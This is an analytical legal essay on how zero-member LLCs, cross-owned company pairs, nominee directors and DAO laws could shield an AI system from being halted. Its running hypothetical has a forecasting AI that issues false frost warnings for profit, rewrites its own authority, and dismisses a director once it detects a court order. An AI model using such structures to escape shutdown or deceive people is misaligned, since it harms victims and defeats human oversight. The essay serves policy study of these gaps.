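# AI-controlled companies and zero-member LLCs as obstacles to shutting an AI down

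## Legal persons, companies and what it means to shut an AI down

An AI-controlled company is one in which an AI system makes the decisions, regardless of who is named in its filings. A limited liability company (LLC) is a US business form whose owners set most of its internal rules by private agreement. A zero-member LLC is one that continues to exist after its last owner has left. Either kind of company could let an AI system hold money, sign contracts and appear in court, which it cannot do by itself. A zero-member LLC controlled by an AI system would have no human owning or running it.

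Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that some US statutes already allow an AI to control an LLC that has no members. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) defends that reading against Matt Scherer, a lawyer who argues that courts would not let an LLC continue once its only member has left. The paper defers a reply to Lynn LoPucki's objection that human survival may depend on rejecting the argument's premises. If someone needs to stop an AI system that is doing harm, a company around the system may make that harder. The company may also make it easier because, unlike a program running on stolen computing power, it has an official address and usually a bank account.

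*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, such as humans, whose fundamental rights no state may revoke, from corporate persons, which a state creates by registration and can dissolve. An AI-controlled company would be a corporate person. It could own property, such as a warehouse, without anyone first deciding whether the AI is conscious, deserves rights or is owed anything else.

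### The company and its parts

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans, companies and cities are all legal persons. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) identifies the Dutch East India Company, in 1602, as the first modern corporate example, and notes that some rulings have given rivers a form of personhood.

Suppose Maria uses an AI system on rented servers to produce weather forecasts, which she sells to farmers. While she trades in her own name, she is the only legal person in the business. She owes the server rent, and if a farmer loses a harvest to a bad forecast and wins a lawsuit, the farmer can go after her savings and her house. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Part 2)*, traces the modern corporation to this kind of personal risk. People who could lose everything they owned would invest only in businesses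 they could watch closely, so companies stayed too small for the large ventures of the colonial and industrial periods. The remedy was to make the company a legal person separate from its owners and to give the owners limited liability, which means that, barring unusual misconduct, they can lose only what they put in.

Maria forms Larkfield LLC by filing a short certificate with the state of Delaware. From then on, Larkfield rents the servers and holds the bank balance, and a farmer with a grievance sues Larkfield. Maria is its member, or owner. A member need not be human, since one company can be a member of another. The members may run the business themselves or appoint a manager, such as a friend of Maria's. The operating agreement, a private contract, sets out who decides what. It might, for instance, require her brother's consent for any purchase above $10,000. Delaware gives the drafters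 wide latitude under a statutory policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract", and every legal construction for putting software in charge of an LLC relies on that freedom.

Larkfield must also keep a registered agent, a person or firm with an address in Delaware that accepts court papers for it. The farmer therefore knows where to deliver a lawsuit even if nobody at Larkfield responds. The agent passes on the papers and has no say in the business.

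Unlike an LLC, a corporation must have a board of directors, which its shareholders elect. Bayern (2016), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, points out that each director must be a natural person under the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for many states' statutes.

Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC lasts indefinitely unless something triggers its dissolution. The trigger can be a date or event named in the operating agreement, a vote of members who hold more than two thirds of the interest in profits, a court decree, or the loss of the last member if nobody takes that member's place within a grace period, normally 90 days. Dissolution begins the winding up, during which the company still exists but may act only to close its affairs by finishing its lawsuits, selling its property, paying its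 creditors and distributing the remainder to its members. The company ceases to exist when someone files a certificate of cancellation after the winding up is complete.

If Larkfield dissolves with $100,000 in the bank and a debt of $40,000 to the server firm, the server firm is paid before Maria. Whoever winds up the company must also set money aside for claims likely to surface within ten years, such as harvest losses that farmers have not yet noticed. If Larkfield owns the forecasting software, the liquidator can sell it like any other company property.

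### Software as somebody's tool

Larkfield's AI system is neither a member nor a manager, and it is not a legal person. Agency law determines when one person's act binds another. If Maria sends an employee to buy a server, she is the principal and the employee is her agent. DeMott explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that both must be persons, meaning that they can hold rights and owe duties, and that a computer program is not a person. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine.

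If the system orders twenty servers overnight where Maria wanted two, the order counts as Larkfield's own, even if neither she nor the programmer foresaw the error. An employer may escape liability when an employee goes off on a private errand and injures someone, but DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is like that employee. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law on electronic contracts, uses the phrase "electronic agent" for a program that deals with others without human review, but its official commentary likewise treats the program as a tool. Even the law of the sea, which sometimes lets a claimant hold a ship itself liable, does not treat the ship as an actor that could, for example, instruct the lawyer who defends it.

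The position is similar in English law. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group on law and technology, assumes that AI has no legal personality, so only people and businesses can be responsible for the harm it causes. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) quotes the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, as saying that nobody can therefore sue or prosecute an AI system.

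The leading American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* of 2006, begins its statement that computer programs are instruments with the words "At present", which leaves room for the law to change. Legislators have since mostly tried to prevent such a change. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states since 2022 that would declare AI systems non-conscious, bar them from legal personhood or make related provisions, and reports that four have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee.

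But the rule that software is a tool presupposes a user, and the user can be a company. When Maria runs Larkfield, a human is ultimately in control. Suppose instead that Larkfield's operating agreement commits the company to follow whatever its forecasting system outputs. The system is still Larkfield's tool, and Larkfield is still the responsible legal person, but the tool's output now determines what the company does. A statute that only denies personhood to AI does not prevent this arrangement, because the legal person is the company. That is why Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, can grant that a hundred lawyers would deny that a robot can buy a house and still hold that an LLC gives software a very close surrogate for that power.

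### Four meanings of "shut it down"

Suppose the forecasting system turns harmful after finding that false frost warnings move crop prices and that Larkfield can profit from the movement. People who call for it to be shut down may mean any of four acts.

One way to shut an AI down is to halt the computation. A technician at the hosting firm stops the process, and the system does nothing further. Alexander and Simon call this an off-switch when it is reversible. The weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the system behaves) and the state (the contents of its memory when it stopped) stay in storage, so somebody can start it again. They observe that digital systems pause between clock cycles anyway, so an off-switch is only a longer pause than usual.

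Deleting the weights and all copies is a different act, which Alexander and Simon call a kill-switch. It is permanent only if no backup survives, which is hard to verify.

People can also cut off money and computing power. For example, a bank can freeze the account, or a hosting firm can decline to renew the lease. The company itself can end by court order, by a decision of its members or under the terms of its operating agreement, through dissolution, winding up and cancellation.

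At Larkfield, each of these can happen without the others. If the technician stops the process on Monday, the files are intact, the rent is paid and the company is in good standing, so a colleague can restart it on Tuesday. If Maria erases every stored file and backup, the running process continues from a copy in the server's memory. Erasing that copy too would also stop the process, so these two acts are not always separate, but Larkfield would still have the money to license another model and resume the frost warnings. If the bank freezes the account while the servers are prepaid to the end of the month, the system goes on issuing false warnings for three more weeks. If Larkfield completes its winding up and Delaware cancels its certificate, the filing does not affect the servers, and if the liquidator sold the software to a trading firm, the system may be running the same evening under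 a new owner.

The last case bears on a claim Alexander and Simon make in passing, that AI systems associated with corporate persons raise no off-switch problem because the state's power to dissolve a corporation is already, in effect, an off-switch for it. Dissolution does end the corporation, but someone has to take a further step to stop the software.

### No members, no human in control, or just a lot of software

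Writers on the subject often group together companies that differ in the way that matters most for shutting an AI down. For example, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Can Autonomous Corporations Teach Us About Legal Personhood?* (2021) uses the label "Autonomous Entities" for corporations that humans do not control and perhaps do not own either. A company can have human owners without being under human control, or the reverse.

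Most companies that people describe as AI-run merely use AI. Larkfield, as Maria first set it up, is one example. The system may set every price and answer every email, and Maria may go months without overruling it, but she can still overrule or replace it, so anyone who wants it halted can contact her.

In a company with no human in control, that call achieves nothing. Maria may still be the sole member, with her name on the tax return, while the operating agreement binds Larkfield to the system's decisions and is practically impossible to amend. Or the agreement may be ordinary, and Maria may follow the system's instructions because it pays her well. The paperwork would differ, but an AI system makes the decisions in both cases, so both are AI-controlled companies as defined at the start. In the second case, though, a court can order Maria to stop following the instructions, and she has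 the power to obey.

A company with no members is a different case. Bayern's 2016 article describes how this could happen innocently in New York. An LLC with a few employees loses its last member, and the employees keep the business going during the process for finding new members. Nobody owns the company during that time, but humans run all of it.

The law already tolerates entities without owners, and the ordinary nonprofit corporation is a familiar example. Bayern cites Henry Hansmann's definition of a nonprofit as an organisation that may not distribute its net earnings to the people who control it. Many American nonprofits also have no members. The board fills its own vacancies, and this arrangement can last for generations.

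The comparison with nonprofits supports the zero-member LLC only up to a point. Nonprofits have no owners, but their directors must be natural persons who owe duties to the organisation, and a state attorney general can usually take them to court if they neglect those duties. If a charity's AI system went wrong, a judge could order the directors to stop it and could fine or jail a director who refused. A memberless LLC run by software has no such people. The charity shows that a company can lack members and still be easy to halt, so the absence of members is a poor measure of the danger. Human directors don't guarantee control either, because a board may sign whatever its software drafts, but a judge would still have someone to give orders to.

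Legislators can combine these features in different ways. *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a government bill for "non-human corporations" in which human shareholders are optional. Even the most autonomous format needs a human legal representative for acts that require a person's signature, and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. A court could therefore summon two people even if the company had no owners, but whether either of them could stop the software would depend on who holds the passwords.

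### The question

An engineer with access to the servers can stop a process without asking a judge. Orders from a court or regulator bind only legal persons, and a program is not one, so the order has to name whoever uses or hosts the program. If that is Maria, trading in her own name, she can type the command to stop it. If it is Larkfield, the order goes to a company that may own the servers, have money to pay a lawyer, and have no human able to comply. Alexander and Simon, writing about AI rights, insist that anyone who says a legal arrangement makes safety more difficult must say "more difficult than what?" Here, the right comparison is with the same software on the same machines without a company. Some obstacles to stopping an AI system, such as copies on distant servers, would exist either way, so only the additional difficulty should be attributed to the company.

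## The company with no members

Suppose Maria wants the forecasting system to carry on without her, and wants nobody, including herself, to be able to overrule it. Bayern (2014) argued in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* that American company law already offers a way to do this. The essay started from bitcoin, a digital currency that people can hold and send without a bank. A program can hold bitcoin too, so one that stores backups for customers could collect its own fees and pay for its own disk space. But to own a building or sue a customer who didn't pay, the program would need a legal person to act through, and Bayern proposed an LLC that nobody owns.

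The idea of an ownerless company dates back to at least 1986, when the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen imagined a corporation that buys back its own shares until no outside shareholder is left. An ordinary corporation is poorly suited to this, though. The Model Business Corporation Act lets shareholders abolish the board if they all agree, but as *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* points out, the act has no provision for abolishing the shareholders, and some of the shares must carry full voting rights. LLC law leaves more room for an ownerless company because it allows freedom of contract.

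### How Maria leaves

Bayern describes the setup in four steps. Someone forms an LLC and becomes its only member, as Maria did with Larkfield. The founder then adopts an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever actions an autonomous system determines, subject to any conditions she adds. She transfers to the company the machines the system runs on, along with any intellectual property that could restrict the system's use. Finally, she withdraws without a replacement, leaving the company with no members.

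Most of this is routine. Nobody now doubts that an LLC can own servers and software or have a single member, though lawyers once regarded the one-member company as a dubious loophole. After Maria withdraws, regulators can still regulate Larkfield, injured farmers can sue it, and the state can try to dissolve it, but no person inside the company has authority over what it does.

The transfer of property looks like a formality, but it matters to anyone who later wants to halt the system. If Maria had kept the copyright in the software or the title to the servers, she could withdraw permission to use them, and a court could order her to do so. Once Larkfield owns both, she has no better right to switch the system off than a stranger has, even if she still remembers the password. (If Larkfield only rents its servers, the hosting firm remains as somebody who can pull the plug.)

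Some founders might give away a working business because they care more about fixing how it will run in future than about income. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems* (Bayern, Burri and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples. One is an online storage service that takes payment, buys space from larger providers and deals with its customers entirely by rule. The other is a digital library modelled on the Internet Archive, whose founder distrusts the people who might run it in future and prefers to commit the money to software. In *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*, the Swiss lawyer Daniel Häusermann suspects that such founders are in the minority. He suggests that demand may be greater for software-run companies with human owners, because the owners will want a say. If he is right, zero-member LLCs would be rare even where the law allowed them, and they would attract people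 who specifically wanted to put a system beyond anyone's control.

### An agreement that follows a program

The operating agreement can give an AI control of the company only if a contract can give legal effect to whatever a program outputs. Bayern's premise, in the abstract of *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, is that agreements are "isomorphic with algorithms". Bayern and colleagues call this the algorithm-agreement equivalence principle.

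The idea extends an ordinary kind of business agreement. Suppose two partners agree that one of them takes 30 per cent of the profit in a good year and 20 per cent in a bad one. Their agreement is already a small algorithm. If they replace the two figures with a complicated formula that only a computer can evaluate, a court will still enforce the result, and Bayern observes that some business owners are already paid this way, with no human following the calculation. With a small extension, the agreement could also let the program's output determine what the company buys, whom it hires and when it sues.

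Bayern's one condition is that a court must be able to verify the system's state or output. Larkfield's agreement might provide that the company places an order whenever the forecasting system issues one signed with a particular cryptographic key. A judge could check the signature without knowing why the system ordered twenty servers. The system does not have to be intelligent. An automatic escrow service would qualify, and Bayern notes in *Business Law Beyond Business* (2021) that a dog could control a company if the operating agreement specified conditions the dog could trigger.

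One objection to this premise is that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce, as the contract scholar Lauren Scholz argued in 2017, though she was not writing about LLCs. Bayern replies that courts enforce far vaguer agreements and a drafter can make the clause as definite as necessary. The reply seems right for a clause like Larkfield's. Nobody can predict what the system will decide, but the clause makes clear how to find out. The same is true of a clause that hands the decisions to a human manager.

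If a technician stops the program, Larkfield keeps its money, property and contracts but loses the only source of instructions that its agreement recognises. Unless the agreement names a replacement, nobody inside the company can spend the money, restart the system or close the business. A founder who foresaw this would name a replacement, or direct a contractor in advance to restart the program whenever it stopped.

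### Ninety days without a member

Critics attack Maria's withdrawal because the law may not allow a company with no members to last. Bayern begins with an ordinary family in which two parents hold their assets in an LLC. When one parent dies, the other becomes the sole member. When the survivor dies, the children who meet some criterion have thirty days to elect to join, so the LLC may have no members for up to thirty days. Legislators foresaw such gaps and wrote rules for them.

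The most influential rule is in the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute on which more than twenty states have based their LLC laws. Its list of events that dissolve an LLC includes "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". If Larkfield's operating agreement had no provision on this, Larkfield would dissolve on the ninetieth day after Maria left.

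Under the wording of the uniform act, Larkfield's agreement could lengthen the 90 days or remove the limit. The act lists the provisions that the parties may not change. The list includes a court's power to dissolve an LLC for fraud, oppression or illegality when a member applies, but not the 90-day rule. In 2014 Bayern conceded that the omission might be an oversight. The 2019 essay has better evidence in the official comment to the 2013 revision, which describes the dissolution events as default rules, meaning rules that apply only where the parties have not agreed otherwise. The comment makes just two exceptions, for dissolution by a court and dissolution through the state's administrative process.

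Under New York's statute, by contrast, an LLC dissolves "at any time there are no members", but an exception can keep it going for 180 days, or for "such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". The agreement can therefore override the 180 days, and the quoted words set no maximum. They do describe a "period", however, and the agreement of Bayern's example New York company includes a process for finding new members. The wording fits a company looking for a new member better than one set up never to have another.

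The same difficulty is plainer in Delaware, where Maria formed Larkfield. The operating agreement can change the length of the grace period for replacing the last member, but it is much less clear that it can remove the need for a new member when that period ends. If Maria set a grace period of five hundred years, a Delaware judge would have to decide whether it was really a grace period. A well-advised founder would probably form the company in a state that had adopted the uniform act's wording.

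### Scherer's reading of the statutes

Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*, argues that the company does not last until the ninetieth day. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so Scherer concludes that an LLC "ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless" (quoted in Bayern).

Bayern answers that New York's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a later section of the same statute plainly allows an LLC to exist for a time with no members. If the definition does not end the company on the first day, a court cannot use it to decide whether the company ends on day 181 or in its fiftieth year. Two scholars had already disagreed on the same question for partnerships, which the uniform partnership act defines as associations of "two or more persons". Robert Hillman argued in 2012 that a partnership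 must therefore dissolve when only one partner is left. Donald Weidner, the reporter responsible for drafting that act, replied that Hillman was treating a definition as a dissolution rule. The Uniform Law Commission, which writes these model statutes, has told its drafters since 1953 to keep substantive provisions out of definitions.

Scherer also argues that the uniform act recognises only LLCs run by members or managers. But the act defines a member-managed LLC as one that is not manager-managed, so a company with neither members nor managers counts as member-managed by default. The classification therefore cannot show that an LLC must have a member or manager. In an earlier blog post, Scherer took New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that managers must be human. That cannot be right, since companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. In the later article,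 Scherer says only that the pronouns are a "legislative Freudian slip".

Bayern has the better of the argument on all of this, but it establishes only that an LLC can survive the departure of its last member, not that it can continue indefinitely without members. That depends on whether an operating agreement may alter the rules on dissolution at all. Scherer maintained that under the uniform act it may not, because nothing in the act expressly authorises it. Bayern reads the act as letting the agreement govern the company's affairs except where the list of fixed rules forbids it. The official comment supports Bayern's reading very directly, but it does not bind a court. It is also a general remark about a whole section, and nothing indicates that its drafters had a permanently ownerless company in mind.

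Bayern does have evidence that legislators considered companies with no members. Virginia's statute refers to an LLC that has none "as of the commencement of its existence", and sets no default time limit for finding a new member after the last one leaves. North Carolina removed its requirement that an LLC have at least one initial member. In Minnesota, the 90-day period starts only after a first member has joined. The uniform act's drafters debated the point and deliberately allowed "shelf" companies, which a lawyer registers in advance and keeps until a client needs one.

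But a shelf company has no members because nobody has started to use it, whereas Larkfield would have none because its owner had left it running. Bayern admits the difference, but replies that most of Scherer's technical arguments, if correct, would rule out both. This is a good answer to Scherer, but it gives little reason to think that a legislature that approved of empty shells also approved of working businesses that belong to nobody.

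Even if a court agreed with Scherer that Larkfield had dissolved on the ninetieth day, it could still have a running system to deal with, because a dissolved LLC continues to exist during its winding up. Bayern adds that winding up may take years, that people who were never members may carry it out, and that a program might make those decisions too. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York appeal decision in which dissolution meant a corporation's "utter extinction", but the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year.

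### Where the law insists on a human

Häusermann examined whether Bayern's construction would work in Switzerland and found that it mostly would not. A Swiss company may let an autonomous system manage its activities, but its supreme governing body must consist of one or more humans, and neither a stock corporation nor an LLC may be without members. Bayern and colleagues, including Häusermann, explain why a corporation needs members. A Swiss corporation cannot vote its own shares, so if it owned all of them, nobody could vote at its annual meetings. Its directors also have a strong motive to monitor the software, because if a court held that they had unlawfully delegated their powers to it, they could be liable for its decisions as if they had made them themselves.

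The closest Swiss equivalent to a zero-member LLC is the foundation, a body of property that its founder dedicates to a purpose. A foundation never has members, and Häusermann thinks a not-for-profit one could own an autonomous system and have the system's activity as its purpose. But anyone who needed to halt that system would find a foundation far easier to deal with than a zero-member LLC. Bayern and colleagues report that the Swiss government requires at least three trustees, all of them human, and that a public authority permanently supervises most foundations.

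German lawyers have debated the ownerless company for much longer. They call it the *Kein-Mann-GmbH*, the no-man company, and the debate goes back to a 1915 article by Max Hachenburg, who thought such a company could last indefinitely. The prevailing opinion today is that it can exist only for a transitional period before dissolution. One of the main objections has been that a company without members has no body capable of making decisions. Bayern and colleagues point out that an autonomous system could make them, but they also note an obstacle that is harder to overcome, since German law allows only natural persons to be directors.

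None of this refutes Bayern's reading of American statutes. The 2019 essay does not reply to Häusermann, and it hardly needs to, because Bayern claims only that some American state permits the construction. He argues that one is enough, since other states would apply the law of the state where the company was formed to its internal organisation. The Swiss comparison does show that the construction is possible because American legislators chose not to require a human in an LLC's governing body. Swiss law has that requirement, which alone would ensure that a court had somebody to give orders to.

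### What a court would do

A simpler prediction underlies Scherer's points about definitions, which is that a judge would call a company consisting of a program and a bank account absurd and refuse to allow it, even if the statute's wording permitted it. Bayern replies that the result will not look absurd by the time anyone asks a judge about it. Bayern is not defending literal readings of statutes, and would willingly give one up if it led to bad results.

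Bayern imagines a robot that directs an LLC to buy a house for $350,000. The LLC doesn't have to show the seller its operating agreement. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover who is behind the purchase and sue, though it is unclear what claim they could bring. The judge has no obvious remedy to offer them. Dissolving the company might mean returning the house to the seller, who would also keep the price, or having the state auction it, and neither would remedy a harm anyone has suffered. If the company had been selling a useful online service instead, millions of completed transactions might depend on its having existed.

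This argument is strong for a harmless robot but much weaker for a company that somebody urgently needs to stop. The farmers ruined by Larkfield's false frost warnings have an obvious claim, and a judge who hears it has a practical reason to ask whether the company should exist. Bayern would treat that as a separate question and have the law respond to the abuse rather than to the lack of members. That may well be the better policy, but judges do not separate the two questions as sharply as scholars do, and the first case about a memberless LLC is more likely to involve a harmful company than a blameless homeowner.

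Bayern also argued in 2019 that American policy was moving towards giving software a role in governing companies, and cited a Vermont statute for LLCs that may govern themselves "in whole or in part, through blockchain technology". The trend is less clear now that four states have passed laws against AI consciousness, AI personhood or something related. Those laws do not amend the LLC statutes, but a judge could cite them as evidence that legislators would reject Bayern's result. Vermont's statute gives software a role in governing companies explicitly, so it is weak evidence that statutes which don't mention software do the same.

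The most recent treatment, Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), is divided. In the main text, Fagan writes that entities without human managers are "likely prohibited" and that it "remains uncertain" whether a memberless LLC is lawful after 90 days. In a long footnote, Fagan leans towards Bayern's view, applying the standard canon that a list naming some things implies the exclusion of others. The uniform act's drafters listed the grounds for dissolution that no agreement can waive and did not include the loss of every member, so presumably they meant to leave that one to the parties. Fagan also thinks a memberless LLC is more likely to survive than a partnership without partners, since the law has always treated a partnership as an association of at least two people. The footnote and the main text do not strictly contradict each other, because a lawyer can think that a statute's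 wording favours a result and still doubt that the law allows it, which is roughly the current state of the question.

No court appears to have settled the question. Bayern's 2019 essay predicts at length what courts would do, but neither it nor Fagan's footnote cites a ruling on an LLC whose owner deliberately left it without members. Bayern supports the broader claim that modern courts favor the agreement over the managers with a 2003 Delaware case, *VGS v. Castiel*, in which a company's board of managers tried and failed to overthrow the person with the power to appoint it. Because the agreement in that case protected a person's control, the case is weak support for enforcing an agreement designed to leave no person in control.

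A court that did refuse would have to explain which companies it was refusing. Bayern asks whether a zero-member LLC differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously, and so in practice never act. An LLC can have thousands of members, and its agreement can require them all to consent. If a judge struck down the zero-member LLC but upheld the other, founders would choose the other, or would form two LLCs that own each other. Each of these structures would carry much the same dangers that LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, sees in companies under software control.

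The comparison works well as an argument about the validity of the zero-member LLC, but it omits a difference that matters for halting an AI. The thousands of members may be powerless individually, but they are people with names and addresses, and a judge could order all of them to vote to shut the system down. That would be slow, but in a company with no members it would be impossible, because the judge would have no one to send the order to.

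## AI control of companies that still have members

Maria could avoid the dispute about memberless companies by ensuring that Larkfield always has a member, which could be another company. She could also have a human sign whatever the forecasting system decides, or remain a member herself and stop paying attention. To stop the false frost warnings, a judge needs someone with the legal power to order a halt and the practical means to carry it out. These arrangements differ in whether the company still has such a person.

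### Two companies that own each other

In what Bayern calls cross-ownership, Maria forms a second company, Marlow LLC, and gives both companies an operating agreement that defers to the forecasting system. Larkfield admits Marlow as a member, Marlow admits Larkfield, and Maria withdraws from both. Each company is then the other's only member, so no human owns either one, directly or indirectly, but neither is ever without a member.

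This arrangement avoids the main statutory objections to the zero-member LLC. The uniform act's 90-day period never starts, and the arrangement doesn't depend on a Delaware court accepting a grace period of five hundred years. Each company also fits New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", because LLC statutes count companies as persons. Even sceptics of the zero-member LLC seem to accept this structure. LoPucki doubts Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes, but *Algorithmic Entities* concludes that such a pair, which it calls a dyad, is probably possible under the LLC statutes of nearly every US jurisdiction. According to Bayern, Scherer also appears to accept that such pairs would work in practice.

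A court could still refuse to enforce an agreement that hands every decision to a program, or find the result absurd. A judge may even find two companies that exist only to own each other more contrived than one company whose owner has left. Human directors sometimes use circular ownership to keep themselves in office, however, so it does not by itself indicate that software is in control. Delaware's corporation statute guards against that use by barring a majority-owned subsidiary from voting its parent's shares. LLC statutes typically have no such rule, and Bayern adds that one would make little difference here because the operating agreements already determine what each company does without a vote.

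The cross-owned pair may be worse than a zero-member LLC for someone trying to halt the system. Bayern and colleagues worry that a company whose founders have all left becomes impossible to change, because nobody remains who can amend its constitution. But Larkfield still has a member, Marlow, and the forecasting system decides for Marlow. Since members can ordinarily amend an operating agreement, the system could rewrite the terms of its own authority unless Maria's drafting rules it out. For instance, it could name a backup system to take over if a technician stops it. A weakness of the pair is that if Marlow ceases to exist, Larkfield has no member, and the argument about the ninety days starts again.

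LoPucki argues that AI can control corporations too, while Bayern holds that corporations always need human directors. Delaware's statute requires a board unless the statute itself or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate says that it has no board and that BA 230 LLC manages it instead. The Delaware Secretary of State issued the charter. This shows that Delaware will register such a company, but it is weak evidence of how a court would rule. Under the Model Business Corporation Act, a sole shareholder can abolish the board, and that shareholder can be an LLC that software controls.

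### A human who signs

A nominee holds a position in name while someone else makes the decisions. Suppose Larkfield and Marlow, running without Maria, buy all the shares in a corporation and elect a retired accountant named Tom as its only director. Tom gets his instructions by email and signs whatever he is sent. The law forbids this nearly everywhere, because directors must act in what they themselves believe to be the company's interests. But LoPucki collects a good deal of evidence that many directors still follow whoever appointed them.

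Supplying compliant directors is a large business in offshore havens. LoPucki cites two people whom company records listed as directors of more than 4,000 companies each. One specimen contract requires the nominee director to act only on express written instructions and to resign within seven days of a request. A majority shareholder in a Delaware corporation can remove a director immediately by signing a consent, without waiting for a resignation.

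Tom has legal power while he holds the post. The bank and the hosting firm will treat his signature as the company's, so a judge can order him by name to cancel the server lease. He has no stake in the frost warnings and some fear of jail, so he will probably obey. But he may not know which firm hosts the system, and nobody with 4,000 directorships can know what each company does. The software can also have him removed as soon as it detects the order, and hire a replacement. A nominee therefore gives a court a real chance to halt the system, though the court may have little time to act. That chance is a defect from the founder's point of view, and LoPucki lists it as one for nominee shareholders, who might ignore their instructions or reveal who is giving them.

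A founder could avoid that risk by lying. Bayern points out that someone could set up what is in substance a memberless LLC and list a false name as its member. The judge's order would then name a person who doesn't exist.

### An owner who has stopped looking

In the third route, the AI gains control without a lawyer's help because the member stops paying attention. Maria remains Larkfield's sole member under an ordinary agreement, the system makes money, and after a year or two she stops reading its reports. Bayern and colleagues describe how managers who consult a system can come to defer to it as routine makes them less attentive. They compare such managers to drivers of self-driving cars, who cannot always be expected to take over in an emergency. Thomas Burri, in *How to Bestow Legal Personality on Your Artificial Intelligence*, warns that programmers might then be the only people with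 real influence over the system, and that company law barely covers programmers, if at all.

At Larkfield, this would mean that Maria could order a halt but might not know how to carry it out, while the programmer could stop the process but would have no authority to decide to. As long as Maria can reach the programmer or, failing that, the hosting firm, the main effect is delay, though a few days of false frost warnings could still ruin some farmers.

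In a 2019 essay, Bayern argues that a single cooperating human is enough to make software functionally autonomous, and that the human's formal authority to change the agreement hardly matters. In a longer essay from the same year, he calls the arrangement fragile because the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and keep the profits. The longer essay is right for the purpose of stopping an AI, because a court would order Maria to use her authority to change the agreement. LoPucki's definition of an algorithmic entity excludes such companies because it covers only entities whose software humans can no longer modify.

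A founder can make the arrangement less fragile without removing the humans. The uniform act allows an operating agreement to require that an outsider approve any amendment, or that some condition be met first. Bayern calls these requirements vetogates, a term political scientists use for points where opponents can block a bill. In Bayern's extreme example, a founder pays 1,000 scattered strangers a small sum to become members, and no decision is valid unless 990 of them agree. The founder then pays 20 of them a little more to vote against everything, so at most 980 can ever agree.

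Bayern thinks four sympathisers would work as well, if the agreement required all four to consent to any interference with the software and they promised one another not to interfere or ask a court to dissolve the company. A member who had second thoughts could not then order a halt alone, but the private promise would hardly excuse the members from obeying a judge.

### Laws written for blockchain organisations

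Several American states have passed laws for decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. The members of a DAO typically vote with digital tokens, and its rules run partly as smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain (a shared digital ledger) that carry out an agreement's terms automatically. Wyoming's law originally went partway towards allowing a company without people. Its text, in the Wyoming Legislature's *Article 1*, recognised an "algorithmically managed" DAO as long as its smart contracts could be updated.

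The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022) then removed the algorithmically managed category from the law. Under *§ 17-31-109* of the Wyoming Statutes, management now belongs to the members, or to the members together with the smart contracts, which must still be open to modification. *§ 17-31-105* requires at least one member. Those rules alone might not exclude a cross-owned pair, but *§ 17-31-114* would, because it dissolves a DAO that is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person". The 2022 bill also added a separate ground for dissolving a DAO whose members have all withdrawn.

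Wyoming's test is therefore based on control rather than membership, and control is what matters for a halt. The test depends partly on the company reporting itself. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Statement of Intent to Dissolve* lists the loss of human control among the events that the person completing the form can tick, but a company run by software may have no such person. A more useful provision in the same section of the Wyoming Statutes lets any interested party, presumably including a ruined farmer, petition a court for dissolution. The larger gap is that the chapter governs only companies set up as DAOs. Maria could form an ordinary Wyoming LLC, under a statute based on the uniform act, and the human-control rule would not apply to it.

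Tennessee lets an LLC form as a DAO, or convert into one, and operate through smart contracts. At least one member must sign the founding document, but the state's definition of "person" for business organisations includes entities, so that member apparently doesn't have to be human. Utah has created a separate kind of legal person for DAOs, even though it also has a law against AI personhood, one of two such state laws that *Legal Personhood of Potential People* examines. The drafters of the DAO laws plainly had human token holders in mind, but a program can hold tokens too. Where a statute reserves membership for persons, an LLC the program controls could hold the tokens instead.

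The Institute for Autonomous Companies' *Legal Personhood for Autonomous Entities* reports that the Marshall Islands recognised DAOs by law in 2022, and finds that neither that law nor its American counterparts yet address a company with no human members. This is too sweeping for Wyoming, given the dissolution rule. Elsewhere, laws that do not address such companies do not forbid them either, and Bayern based the zero-member LLC on a similar gap in the statutes.

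### Company forms outside the United States

Bayern and colleagues looked for similar openings in English, German and Swiss law and found nothing as flexible as the American LLC. An English company must have at least one human director. Parliament legislated in 2015 to ban corporate directors, but the ban was not yet in force when Bayern and colleagues wrote in 2017. LoPucki suggests getting round the existing rule by appointing two companies as directors alongside the human, so that they can outvote her. She could not then order a halt on her own authority, but a court could still summon her.

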